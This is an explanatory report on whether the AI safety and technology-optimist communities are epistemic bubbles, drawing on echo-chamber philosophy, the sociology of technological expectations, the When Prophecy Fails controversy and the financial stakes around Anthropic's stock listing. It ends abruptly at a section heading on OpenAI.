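# Whether the AI safety and technology-optimism communities are epistemic bubbles shaped by money and emotion

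## What an epistemic bubble is, and who the two communities are

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, advocates and funders whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technology optimists hold that faster technological progress, including in AI, is the best route to human welfare. Members of each group often say the other believes what suits its income, careers and hopes, and listens mainly to itself. Philosophers call a group whose members do not hear relevant outside views an epistemic bubble ("epistemic" means "relating to knowledge"). Both communities now advise the people who write the rules for AI, so it matters to outsiders whether either one is a bubble and whether money or emotion helps to keep it that way.

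A dispute in October 2025 illustrates most of the issues in this report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a speech titled *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). He wrote that as a child he would turn on the bedroom light and see that the shapes he feared were clothes on a chair. He argued that with AI, humanity has turned on the light and found real creatures. A day later David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", replied on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Quartz reported in *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. Regulatory capture is when firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting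 start-ups. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

Other readers thought the essay was sincere. *We Turned the Light On* (2025), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called it a remarkable statement of Clark's fears and hopes. Reed Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "aren't faking it". Sacks did not deny the danger outright. In remarks from May 2025, which Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reprints, he called loss of control over AI a legitimate worry but said people were hyping it beyond the evidence, and he suspected an agenda. The same two readings, sincere and self-interested, appeared again a year later. Amodei summed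 up his case for regulation as slowing AI progress enough for safety to keep up. A parody shared in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) changed this to slowing competitors enough for Anthropic to stay ahead.

### Leaving voices out and discrediting them

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2018; in print 2020) distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers, which earlier writers had conflated. He defines an epistemic bubble as a social structure that gives its members inadequate coverage of the evidence because it leaves out relevant sources. This can happen without anyone intending it. People choose friends for company and then rely on them for news, but friends tend to resemble each other. Nguyen imagines a network of intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who would keep him well informed about opera but might never mention that his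 country was sliding into fascism.

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community whose members trust each other far more than they trust outsiders. The community creates this gap by discrediting outsiders as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and by inflating insiders' credentials. Members must also share certain core beliefs, some of which justify the distrust. They may still read the other side every day. *Escape the echo chamber*, Nguyen's essay for a general audience, cites research on followers of the American radio host Rush Limbaugh, who regularly read mainstream news but did not accept it.

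Someone in a bubble who meets a strong outside argument has no standing reason to dismiss it, so exposure alone can burst the bubble. Someone in an echo chamber has already been taught not to believe the speaker, and exposure can even strengthen their belief. Suppose a group's leaders tell its members that corrupt critics will soon call the group a cult. When critics do, the members trust their leaders more than before. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this evidential pre-emption. The members overlook that the prediction would have come true even if the critics were honest.

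Choosing peers for their views can also inflate confidence. Nguyen gives the example of a man who gathers peers because they favour the Paleo diet, then treats their agreement about the diet as confirmation. A forum that attracts people who already fear AI produces agreement in the same way, as does an investment firm that hires people who already believe in AI. In both cases the agreement should add little to anyone's confidence, even if each member reached the view independently.

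Nguyen proposes a test for bubbles in *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018), a post on Cardiff University's blog. A person takes their filters off, follows sources from other camps for a while, and sees whether new information and arguments keep changing their mind. In a community, the corresponding signs would be reading lists and panels that rarely reach outside the group, and members who cannot state the main objections to their own view. For echo chambers, Nguyen suggests asking whether the community's beliefs undermine trust in anyone who rejects its central tenets. Other signs are a private vocabulary that sets insiders apart and a stock explanation of why critics say what they do.

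Applied mechanically, that check would misclassify many healthy groups as echo chambers. Medical researchers dismiss most of the theories that strangers send them, because otherwise they would get no work done. Nguyen argues that such groups differ from echo chambers because they try to base their distrust on reliability, whereas an echo chamber distrusts people merely for being outsiders. An accusation of self-interest can reflect either kind of distrust. "She holds shares in the company" may be a fair reason to treat one person's testimony with care. But a community that raises the point against everyone who disagrees, and nobody who agrees, shows one sign of being an echo chamber.

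Some philosophers doubt that the concept picks out anything bad. Brian Carey and Elizabeth Ventham (2025), in *There is no fresh air*, argue that the existing definitions, including Nguyen's, fit almost every social group, and that people with limited time and knowledge need such groups to get by. Jennifer Lackey had argued in *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021) that echo chambers are not in themselves a problem for knowledge, and that the content circulating in them is what matters. If these philosophers are right, showing that the AI safety community or the optimists live in an echo chamber would not settle whether their beliefs about AI are false. It would still be worth asking what each community's distrust rests on, because a group can have good or bad reasons for distrust whether or not it is called an echo chamber.

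Sacks answered Clark within a day, so the two communities evidently hear each other. The charge that they omit each other's views therefore looks weaker than the charge that they discredit each other. Omission is more plausible for third parties. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026), Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objects that the debate has returned to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's prospects), while present dangers, such as military uses of AI, get less attention. People who share her view could fairly say that both communities leave them out.

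### Motivated reasoning and the kinds of stake

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence, usually without noticing, so as to reach the conclusion one wants. People do this largely by putting more effort into finding flaws in unwelcome evidence than in welcome evidence. For example, an engineer with shares in an AI company might read an alarming paper line by line until she finds a flaw, but read only the abstract of a reassuring one. The flaw may be real, but her error is that she never looked for one in the reassuring paper. A safety researcher whose grant depends on AI being dangerous could make the same error in reverse.

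Unlike a liar, a motivated reasoner believes what she says, and would say it in private and under oath. People arguing about Anthropic often confuse the two. Sacks alleges something deliberate when he uses the word "strategy". If Albergotti is right that Clark is sincere, that allegation is false, but the milder allegation, that Clark's position has shaped what he sincerely thinks, could still be true.

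Jacob Coxon's case raises the same issue. Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that both companies were "gambling with our lives", as Kaitlyn Huamani reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). He insisted that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he said that executives voice their fears in private but tone them down in the press. This is one man's account of his colleagues, and it counts against the theory that they invent the danger to sell products, but it isn't evidence of how they came to believe in it.

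A stake is anything a person gains or loses if a claim is believed or true. Financial stakes include salary, equity, grants and investments. Anthropic's stock-market listing in late 2026 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, so equity there is a very large stake. It is debatable which way that stake pushes shareholders, who might profit from playing down danger or from making the product seem immensely powerful. Emotional stakes include hope, fear, identity, belonging and meaning. A person has an emotional stake if they expect AI to cure a parent's illness, or if their friendships, marriage and sense of purpose all grew out of work to prevent a catastrophe. Nguyen reports a suggestion that people enter echo chambers partly for community and the sense of belonging to an in-group.

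Outsiders can count financial stakes, demand their disclosure and sometimes remove them, but they can do little of this with emotional stakes. Coxon gave up shares that would have vested about two months later, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, which cites the news site Axios. He said he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. He still had an emotional stake in being right, like anyone who has publicly quit a career over a prediction. It takes experiments and surveys to measure how strongly either kind of stake affects beliefs.

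### The AI safety community

Most people in this community think that competition pushes companies to build AI systems far more capable than humans, even though developers do not yet know how to make such systems reliably do what people intend. They call this problem alignment. They work in non-profit research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, in universities, in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and in safety teams inside the frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. Much of their discussion happens on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and at conferences such as The Curve, where Clark gave his speech.

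Many of them came to the subject through effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose members try to work out, from data and careful argument, how their money and careers can help others most. It began around 2010, with Oxford philosophers among its founders, and its early projects compared charities for the global poor by how much good each dollar did. Effective altruists choose causes by asking how large, neglected, and tractable a problem is. Existential risk ranks high on size, especially if one counts future generations, and for a long time few people worked on it, so the movement became an early funder of AI safety. The two groups only partly overlap, since many effective altruists work on malaria or farm animals and many safety researchers reject the label.

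Members often exchange estimates of P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The figure expresses a degree of belief that nobody can derive from a record of past cases, and two people who quote one may have different time spans or outcomes in mind. The Czech magazine Computertrends reports in *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI s varováním* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. His P(doom) must be at least that high, since it also covers later years and catastrophes short of extinction. He thinks present models pose little risk and worries about a future superintelligence. The magazine adds that the estimate is his own, not the company's, and that many researchers put the risk far lower or at zero.

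Members of the community also disagree with each other, especially about whether to build the technology. In Albergotti's article, the commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but says their sincerity makes the company's mission hypocritical, because if people who fear AI are building it, everyone else may feel free to build it too.

### The technology optimists

The optimists are less organised around institutions. They include venture capitalists, company founders, some economists and, since 2025, senior American officials, and they argue on X, in newsletters and on podcasts such as All-In, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Marc Andreessen published a *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. A more militant wing calls itself "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a play on effective altruism. Optimists see delay itself as harmful because it postpones medicines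 and growth. Freedom Bunker also quotes Sacks as saying that an approval process like the one for drugs would take years and hand victory to China.

The technology optimists agree with one another more about regulation than about AI. Mathew Ingram's *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2025) describes accelerationists as people who expect super-intelligent machines to solve all of humanity's problems. According to Albergotti, Sacks expects gradual improvement in a competitive market and regards predictions of doom and mass unemployment as refuted. Accelerationists therefore share Hubinger's belief that AI will become very powerful, while Sacks does not. Nor do the people who worry about AI always expect larger effects from it. Clark has warned of AI's dangers, but Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact* contrasts his forecast of 3 to 5 per cent economic growth with the 20 to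 30 per cent that it attributes to techno-optimists.

### People who hold both outlooks

Clark's title expresses both optimism and fear, and many of his colleagues in the industry would endorse both. In July 2026, Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and other senior figures signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that realising AI's potential may require the option of taking more time to deal with its risks, according to *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* on the Greek site Insider.gr. Hubinger works for a company that sells AI, but he replied to Coxon's resignation that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, thought many people at OpenAI did not grasp the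 scale of the risk, while people at Anthropic grasped it and felt trapped in a race.

The usual labels hide this overlap. "Doomer" is mostly a term of abuse for people who warn about AI. The e/acc wing calls itself "accelerationist", but critics also use the word as an insult for anyone who opposes a particular regulation. "Effective altruism" has become a pejorative too. Charles Wilcox's column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (2026) calls it a "bizarre, left-wing ideology" and treats Anthropic's warnings as a campaign for market advantage.

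### What the dispute turns on

Behind the insults lie four questions on which evidence or argument can make progress:

- Do stakes change what people believe about a matter like this one, and if so by how much?
- Do the members of each community hear outsiders, and do they weigh what outsiders tell them?
- Whose forecasts about AI have held up?
- If a person has a motive for believing a claim, what follows about the claim?

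Sacks assumes an answer to the last of these when he attacks Clark, and the safety community often does the same when it talks about investors. The former congressman Adam Kinzinger separates the claim from the motive. In *AI Could Be Dangerous* he takes Coxon's warning seriously but distrusts the executives who took it up within days, because they have the most money at stake in the outcome of the debate.

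## How groups come to believe in a transformative technology

People who expect a technology to change the world have to start believing in it before it exists, so they rely on promises, each other's confidence and old stories about the future. Sociologists, historians and psychologists have studied how such beliefs take hold in other fields, and critics of both AI communities draw on their work.

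### How a promise becomes an obligation

The sociology of expectations studies how claims about the future affect the present. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes this as looking at the future rather than into it. For example, sociologists in this field ask who claims that stem cells will cure a disease and who funds the research as a result, rather than whether the claim is true. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a collection of such studies.

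Much of this research builds on the work of Harro van Lente, a Dutch sociologist who treats a technological promise as an unwritten contract. Suppose some researchers claim that a new method will solve an important problem. Funders who believe them pay for the work, and students move into the field because it has jobs. Researchers and funders then turn the promise into an agenda of tasks, such as getting a component to work by a certain year. Once other people have made plans around those tasks, the researchers can't easily drop them. A laboratory that gives up lets down its funders, and a company that stays out risks losing the market to a rival. By this stage the promise is an obligation, although nobody has yet shown that it can be kept. The money and effort do make success more likely.

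Moore's law is the standard example of a promise that came true in this way. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Chipmakers and their suppliers later wrote shared roadmaps, which set out what each generation of machinery had to achieve and when. Companies expected competitors to overtake them if they planned for slower progress. The doubling continued for decades, partly because so many engineers worked to a schedule that assumed it. Shared expectations were not enough on their own, because the doubling also had to be physically possible.

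The race between AI companies works in a similar way. A company that expects its rivals to build very powerful AI has a reason to build it first, and its spending gives the rivals the same reason. Coxon said that people at Anthropic felt trapped in a race, which describes a promise that had become an obligation. Warnings can also intensify the race if people who fear AI conclude that careful people should build it before careless ones do.

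Some promises are hard to argue with. Van Lente points out that almost everyone cherishes "progress" without defining it, so a person who opposes a particular technology can seem to oppose progress itself. Brown and Michael cite a study of parliamentary debates on embryology in which speakers who appealed to hope were almost impossible to challenge. This helps the technology optimists. Safety advocates have a different advantage, because almost any precaution seems small compared with human extinction.

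### The case of pig organs

Brown and Michael use the example of xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs and tissues into people. The idea had fallen into disrepute before new genetic techniques revived it around 1990. Researchers hoped to give pig tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, so that patients' bodies would accept it. A leading British company announced breakthroughs in preclinical work and expected to begin clinical trials in 1996.

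Interviewees later told Brown and Michael how the promise spread. A large drug company put in money because, according to one researcher, transplant patients would need drugs to suppress their immune systems. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the technology. A government regulator recalled that the field's oversight committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, because everyone expected whole organs rather than, for example, cells for treating the brain.

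The researchers had thought their main obstacle was hyperacute rejection, in which the immune system attacks a new organ almost at once. They overcame it, then found other immune barriers. Many researchers became depressed and left the field, and the patients' associations stopped campaigning.

By the time of the interviews, nearly everyone agreed that the early hopes had been naive. They disagreed about whether hopes for stem cells, which were then new, would prove naive too. A kidney surgeon thought they would not, because putting a pig's kidney into a person went "against basic biology" and growing human cells did not. A senior researcher at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to run into the same problems. He said people in new fields exaggerate because they need money.

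People argue about AI in much the same way. Sceptics list the field's past disappointments, and believers accept the list but say the obstacles are different this time. Brown and Michael warn that sceptics can reason in a circle if they treat high hopes as proof that a technology is immature, and its immaturity as proof that the hopes will fail, without learning anything about the technology.

They also explain why so little restrains exaggeration. A founder gains as soon as the share price rises, even if the company never delivers what it promised. If it fails, investors, patients and policymakers suffer most of the harm, and the founder may already have moved on to something newer.

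The Roslin researcher had wondered whether pig-organ research might have a "phase two", with new people and sturdier methods. Since 2022, surgeons have transplanted gene-edited pig hearts and kidneys into a small number of living patients. The enthusiasts of the 1990s underestimated how long the work would take and how hard it would be, but they may still prove right about the technology.

### The certainty trough

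In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposes that uncertainty about a technology is high among the people who produce knowledge about it, falls among those who use that knowledge, and rises again among outsiders. The certainty trough is the dip in the middle of his diagram of this pattern. He calls it an oversimplification to assume that the people closest to a technology trust it most and that people who know nothing about it fear it. MacKenzie had earlier written *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance.

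Engineers who build and test missile guidance systems know how many judgement calls lie behind an official accuracy figure, and that nobody has fired the missiles along the routes they would take in a war. The officers and officials who run the missile programme hear few of these doubts, and they are the most certain. People who distrust the whole institution, or who favour a competing technology such as bombers, are uncertain like the engineers, but Brown and Michael say their reasons are often moral, economic or political rather than technical.

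In AI, the builders are the researchers who train and test models. MacKenzie's theory predicts that they will be cautious about what a model can do, because they see how much a result can depend on the wording of a question or the choice of test. It predicts that the most certain people will be those who rely on such results without producing them, such as executives who have committed their companies to an AI strategy. It also predicts doubt among outsiders who dislike the industry or work on a different approach to AI.

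The trough therefore doesn't coincide with either community. An investor who is sure that AI will cure most diseases and a campaigner who is sure that it will kill everyone may both have become certain by reading charts that other people made. Someone who trains models can belong to either community, or to both.

Brown and Michael add that one person can occupy two positions. Scientists who found companies use their own research to attract investors, and in that role they express far more certainty than in the laboratory, without necessarily feeling any contradiction. Coxon's claim that AI executives sound more frightened in private than in the press may describe a similar switch, though their doubts concern safety. Brown and Michael also found that the certainty trough changes over time. As the difficulties with pig organs became widely known, fewer people remained certain.

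MacKenzie's curve is a rough sketch that several case studies suggest, and Brown and Michael call their own interviews a small snapshot, so a person's job title is not a reliable guide to their confidence. The curve also describes confidence rather than accuracy. An engineer who doubts a test result may think the model is more capable than the test suggested, or less. A cautious engineer could therefore reasonably be more worried about AI than a confident salesman. Hubinger's estimate of the danger is itself an expression of uncertainty.

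### Salvation and apocalypse

Another explanation for strong beliefs about AI is that they are religious beliefs in technical language. The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers have pursued a kind of salvation since the Middle Ages, when some monks came to see the practical arts as a way to recover what Adam had lost in the Fall. Noble found the same hope in space travel, genetic engineering and AI.

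Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made a more detailed comparison in *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He read popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and found the same plot as in Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Believers feel out of place in a flawed world and expect history to end suddenly and a perfected world to follow, where people have new, immortal bodies. In Moravec's and Kurzweil's versions, people get these bodies by copying their minds into machines. Geraci thought that such promises also won the field prestige and funding, much as van Lente would expect.

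People who fear AI have stories of this sort too. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* recounts how a LessWrong user imagined a future AI that would forever torture, in a simulated hell, everyone who had failed to help create it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, deleted the post and said the idea had given some members nightmares.

Familiar plots help explain why beliefs about AI are memorable and can give people a sense of purpose. But a forecast can resemble a religious story and still be true. After 1945 people described nuclear weapons in the language of the Book of Revelation, and the weapons could destroy cities. Almost any forecast of enormous benefit or harm will resemble a story about paradise or the end of the world, whether the forecast is right or wrong. Similarly, an essay in New Lines Magazine traces Yudkowsky's views to a small online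 community that had spent years obsessing over one subject. It says this calls for scepticism, but concedes that it doesn't make him wrong.

The comparison with faith is stronger when it concerns how people hold a belief. No measurement can correct a prophet, because she relies on revelation. Someone who forecasts the arrival of powerful AI should be able to say what results would change his mind, and if he can't, the comparison is fair.

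### What believers do when a prediction fails

Critics who compare a movement to a cult often have in mind the 1956 study *When Prophecy Fails*. In it, the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a group formed around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages. Martin predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists and several paid observers joined the group, pretending to believe.

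No saucers came. Early that morning Martin announced a new message that the group had spread so much light that God had cancelled the flood. According to the book, the members had mostly avoided publicity before then, but now they began calling newspapers themselves. The psychologists had predicted that people who had given up a great deal for a belief, and who had fellow believers around them, would cling to it after it failed and try harder to convert others. They expected new converts to ease the discomfort of holding a belief that the facts contradicted. Festinger called this discomfort cognitive dissonance. If he was right, a missed deadline for powerful AI could leave people who had built careers on it more convinced than before.

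In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly compares the book with the researchers' notes, which an archive at the University of Michigan recently unsealed. He concludes that the book's central claims are false and that its authors knew this. The group had in fact been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of Martin's main followers, had written to editors about the prophecy, and a UFO magazine printed his letter. Martin had clashed with the local police over her attempts to convert high school students.

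Kelly also finds that the psychologists classified similar events differently to suit their theory. In early December Martin spent over an hour explaining her prophecy to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the psychologists treated this as part of a period of little recruiting. When she spent an hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, they called it proselytising.

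The researchers helped cause the behaviour they reported. Martin's followers revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to appear, he mocked Martin's first explanation, left the house, and told Laughead that his faith was wavering. Laughead, who had lost his job over the prophecy, replied, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in despair, brightened and wrote the message about the cancelled flood. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* notes that the researchers and their observers made up about a third of the group.

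Afterwards the group broke up. Within months Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prophecy. Kelly also lists four studies of other religious groups that did not find the surge in recruiting Festinger had predicted.

Some scholars had already dropped the claim about recruiting but kept the one about survival. Kelly quotes Dawson (1999), in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*, as concluding that many groups survive a failed prophecy. Kelly replies that researchers can find surviving groups far more easily than vanished ones, and that a Canadian group on Dawson's list of survivors was already defunct.

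Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting is narrow. Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and Gulyas doubts that the study's flaws weaken the theory of cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly thinks. Gulyas and Kelly disagree mainly about which belief the failure refuted. Kelly agrees that Martin and the Laugheads kept believing in aliens, but says this was common in their circles and that only continued faith in the flood prophecy would support Festinger.

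AI forecasts raise the same problem. A person who predicted human-level AI by 2025 and then changes the date to 2030 has abandoned a specific claim but kept a general one. Optimists do this too. New Lines Magazine observes that for more than ten years, Elon Musk has been promising a crewed mission to Mars within ten years. Changing the date is reasonable if the forecaster also puts less trust in the method that produced the old date.

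Forecasts stated as probabilities are harder to refute. Suppose someone gives a 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. The chance that humanity survives AI for those ten years is 90 per cent if she is right and 100 per cent if there is no danger, so survival should hardly change anyone's mind. She could keep her general view without the psychology that Festinger described. If Kelly is right, critics have lost their most famous reason for expecting either community to become more fervent after a failed forecast, but they may still find that its members learn too little from one.

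### One family tree for both communities

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres think that the optimists and the safety advocates belong to a single movement. In an article in the journal First Monday in April 2024, Gebru and Torres ask why so many companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. They answer with a list of seven ideologies, whose initials spell TESCREAL:

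- Transhumanism is the project of using technology to overcome the limits of human biology.
- Extropianism is a strongly libertarian form of transhumanism from the late 1980s and 1990s.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that machine intelligence will soon bring a sudden break in history.
- Cosmism, in its modern form, looks forward to minds spreading through the universe.
- Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong.
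- Effective altruism is the philanthropic movement that helped to fund AI safety.
- Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

The seven share people as well as ideas. The biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. In the 1990s Yudkowsky was on the same Extropian mailing list as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work on existential risk later influenced many effective altruists. Torres has argued that accelerationists and effective altruists want much the same future, in which superintelligent machines help humanity or its digital successors to fill the galaxy, and that they disagree mainly about how dangerous it is to get there.

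Gebru and Torres trace the vision behind the movement to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century. They say that racist, sexist and ableist attitudes remain widespread in the movement, and that its members use words like "safety" to escape accountability. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, because engineers know how to make such systems safe.

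Their thesis helps explain some puzzling facts, such as why so many people in AI companies hold both outlooks. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) also describes a tension between utopia and ruin at the centre of AI safety, and draws on an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues. But Wang traces a different lineage, starting with Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), rather than with Huxley. Wiener warned in 1960 that machines that learn could exceed their designers' limits and come to dominate people. His argument was based on how such machines work and doesn't depend on eugenics.

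In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes replied to an early version of the thesis on a transhumanist think tank's blog, calling it a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They were defending their own side, but many people do fit the scheme poorly, including Sacks and the effective altruists who work on malaria. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who did much of the founding work on modern neural networks, had long scientific careers before they became prominent for warning about AI's risks. Globaia, whose online guide summarises the article, adds that many people working on AI are unaware of any connection to these ideologies.

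The grouping also hides the disagreement that matters most to a government. Some members of the supposed movement want a law to halt the training of larger models, and others want to repeal existing laws. Knowing that both sides dream of colonising the galaxy does not help a legislator choose between these policies.

An idea's origin also doesn't show whether it is true. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson, both committed eugenicists, developed the statistics of correlation, which statisticians with entirely different politics use every day. But an idea's origin does matter when people treat agreement as evidence. If an optimist and a safety advocate both learned to expect superintelligence from the same few writers, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, like the agreement of Nguyen's Paleo dieters.

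### How belief spreads and whether it is true

The Expectations Network, a group of researchers who study expectations about new technologies, says that early hype is often vastly out of proportion to what follows. Someone who knows nothing else about a technology should therefore discount its promoters' claims. This doesn't establish how much to discount claims about AI, because scholars may be more likely to study spectacular disappointments than promises that companies quietly kept.

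Beliefs can also change the outcome. Confidence that chips would get faster helped engineers make them faster. A warning can lead people to prevent the harm it predicts, which may make those who gave it look wrong. Before 2000, programmers repaired a great deal of software that couldn't handle the new date, and when little went wrong, some people concluded there had never been a danger.

The spread of a belief usually reveals little about its truth. Moore's law and xenotransplantation both attracted money, acquired timetables and made people afraid of falling behind. An investor in 1995 who recognised this pattern in the excitement over pig-organ transplants would still have needed an immunologist to explain what problems might remain after hyperacute rejection was overcome.

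## The case that money leads the AI industry to understate risk

Independent advice is harder to find in AI than it was in pig-organ transplantation in 1995, when an investor with doubts could have asked an immunologist who owned no shares in the companies. Many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that sell them and receive part of their pay in shares. Critics think this makes the industry's judgements of danger unreliable, even when the people making them are honest.

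### How the bias would work

Critics argue that a person whose wealth depends on building AI will tend to find reasons why building it is safe enough. She might even see a serious chance of catastrophe, but believe that her company's tests will catch any problem in time, or that a less careful company would build the same thing if hers stopped. Both beliefs could be true, but critics suspect motivated reasoning.

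A company can also become complacent without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 100 researchers are qualified to work at an AI company, and 40 of them think its work is too dangerous. If 30 of those 40 refuse to join and everyone else accepts, 10 of the company's 70 researchers will think the work is too dangerous. That is 14 per cent, compared with 40 per cent of all 100. The staff, if asked about the danger, will give a more reassuring answer than the full group would.

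Promotion can have a similar effect. A tester who delays a product visibly costs the company money, while any accident she may have prevented goes unseen. If managers reward people who get products out, less worried staff will tend to rise. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle as high as about 1 in 100, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. NASA's managers were under pressure to keep the shuttle flying, even though they owned no shares that depended on it.

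Finally, people worried about safety leave AI companies, which makes the remaining staff less worried on average. Several former employees told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Jan Leike, one of OpenAI's senior safety researchers, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as TIME reported. Such resignations don't necessarily make the industry as a whole less worried, because people who resign can move to another AI company. Leike joined Anthropic that same month.

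### Anthropic's flotation

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, more than any previous initial public offering (IPO), and another $26 billion in a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The banks managing the offering then bought extra shares, which brought the IPO's total to $93.5 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

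The shares rose on the first day to close at $97.17. Reports of the company's value that evening differ because they count different shares. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) gives about $1.3 trillion for existing shares, and $1.8 trillion including those that employees and others have a right to receive. By the close on 24 November, the shares had fallen to $81.91, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*.

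Reports of staff numbers also differ. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) put the number at more than 2,500 in August. The company's registration statement lists 5,300 on 30 September, up from about 940 at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026). NPR estimates that these 5,300 people hold $232 billion in shares and similar rights, an average of about $44 million each. The average is much lower if the total includes the founders' holdings, and people who joined early own far more than recent recruits. The options let their holders buy shares at an average price of $2.89.

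Most of this wealth still depends on the share price. Eligible staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day, and can sell another 35 per cent after the company publishes its results for 2026. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company puts safety ahead of profit, the share price will react and investors will have reason to apply pressure.

Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170 per cent in the year to September 2026, so more than 3,000 of its 5,300 employees joined during that year, when a job there was already a likely route to wealth. Employees who joined in 2021, by contrast, chose a small laboratory with no product.

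Anthropic's leaders seem to share the worry. Fore, citing the news site Axios, reports that interviewers have asked candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on an anonymous forum that he had admitted he would not be happy. The question may put off a few people who care only about money, but it is a weak filter. Candidates can guess what the company wants to hear, and some pay more than $4,000 for interview coaching.

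### The founders' pledge

Each of the seven founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion and has pledged to give away 80 per cent of it. The registration statement describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable, according to IBTimes UK. Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) values the pledges at $112 billion at the offering price. Fulfilling them would leave the founders with about $28 billion, or $4 billion each.

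If the founders keep their word, they will personally gain much less from a high share price than their holdings suggest, but they will still have a reason to want one. A founder who plans to spend his shares on fighting malaria can save more lives if the share price is higher. Many employees are in the same position, because Anthropic matches their gifts of shares, at three to one for those who have been there longest. The chance to save children's lives might lead someone to take a risk with AI that they would be ashamed to take for a bigger house.

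Founders Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, also each sold more than $280 million of their shares the day after the debut, The Straits Times reports. Each sold between 1 and 2 per cent of what they owned.

### Shares and silence at OpenAI

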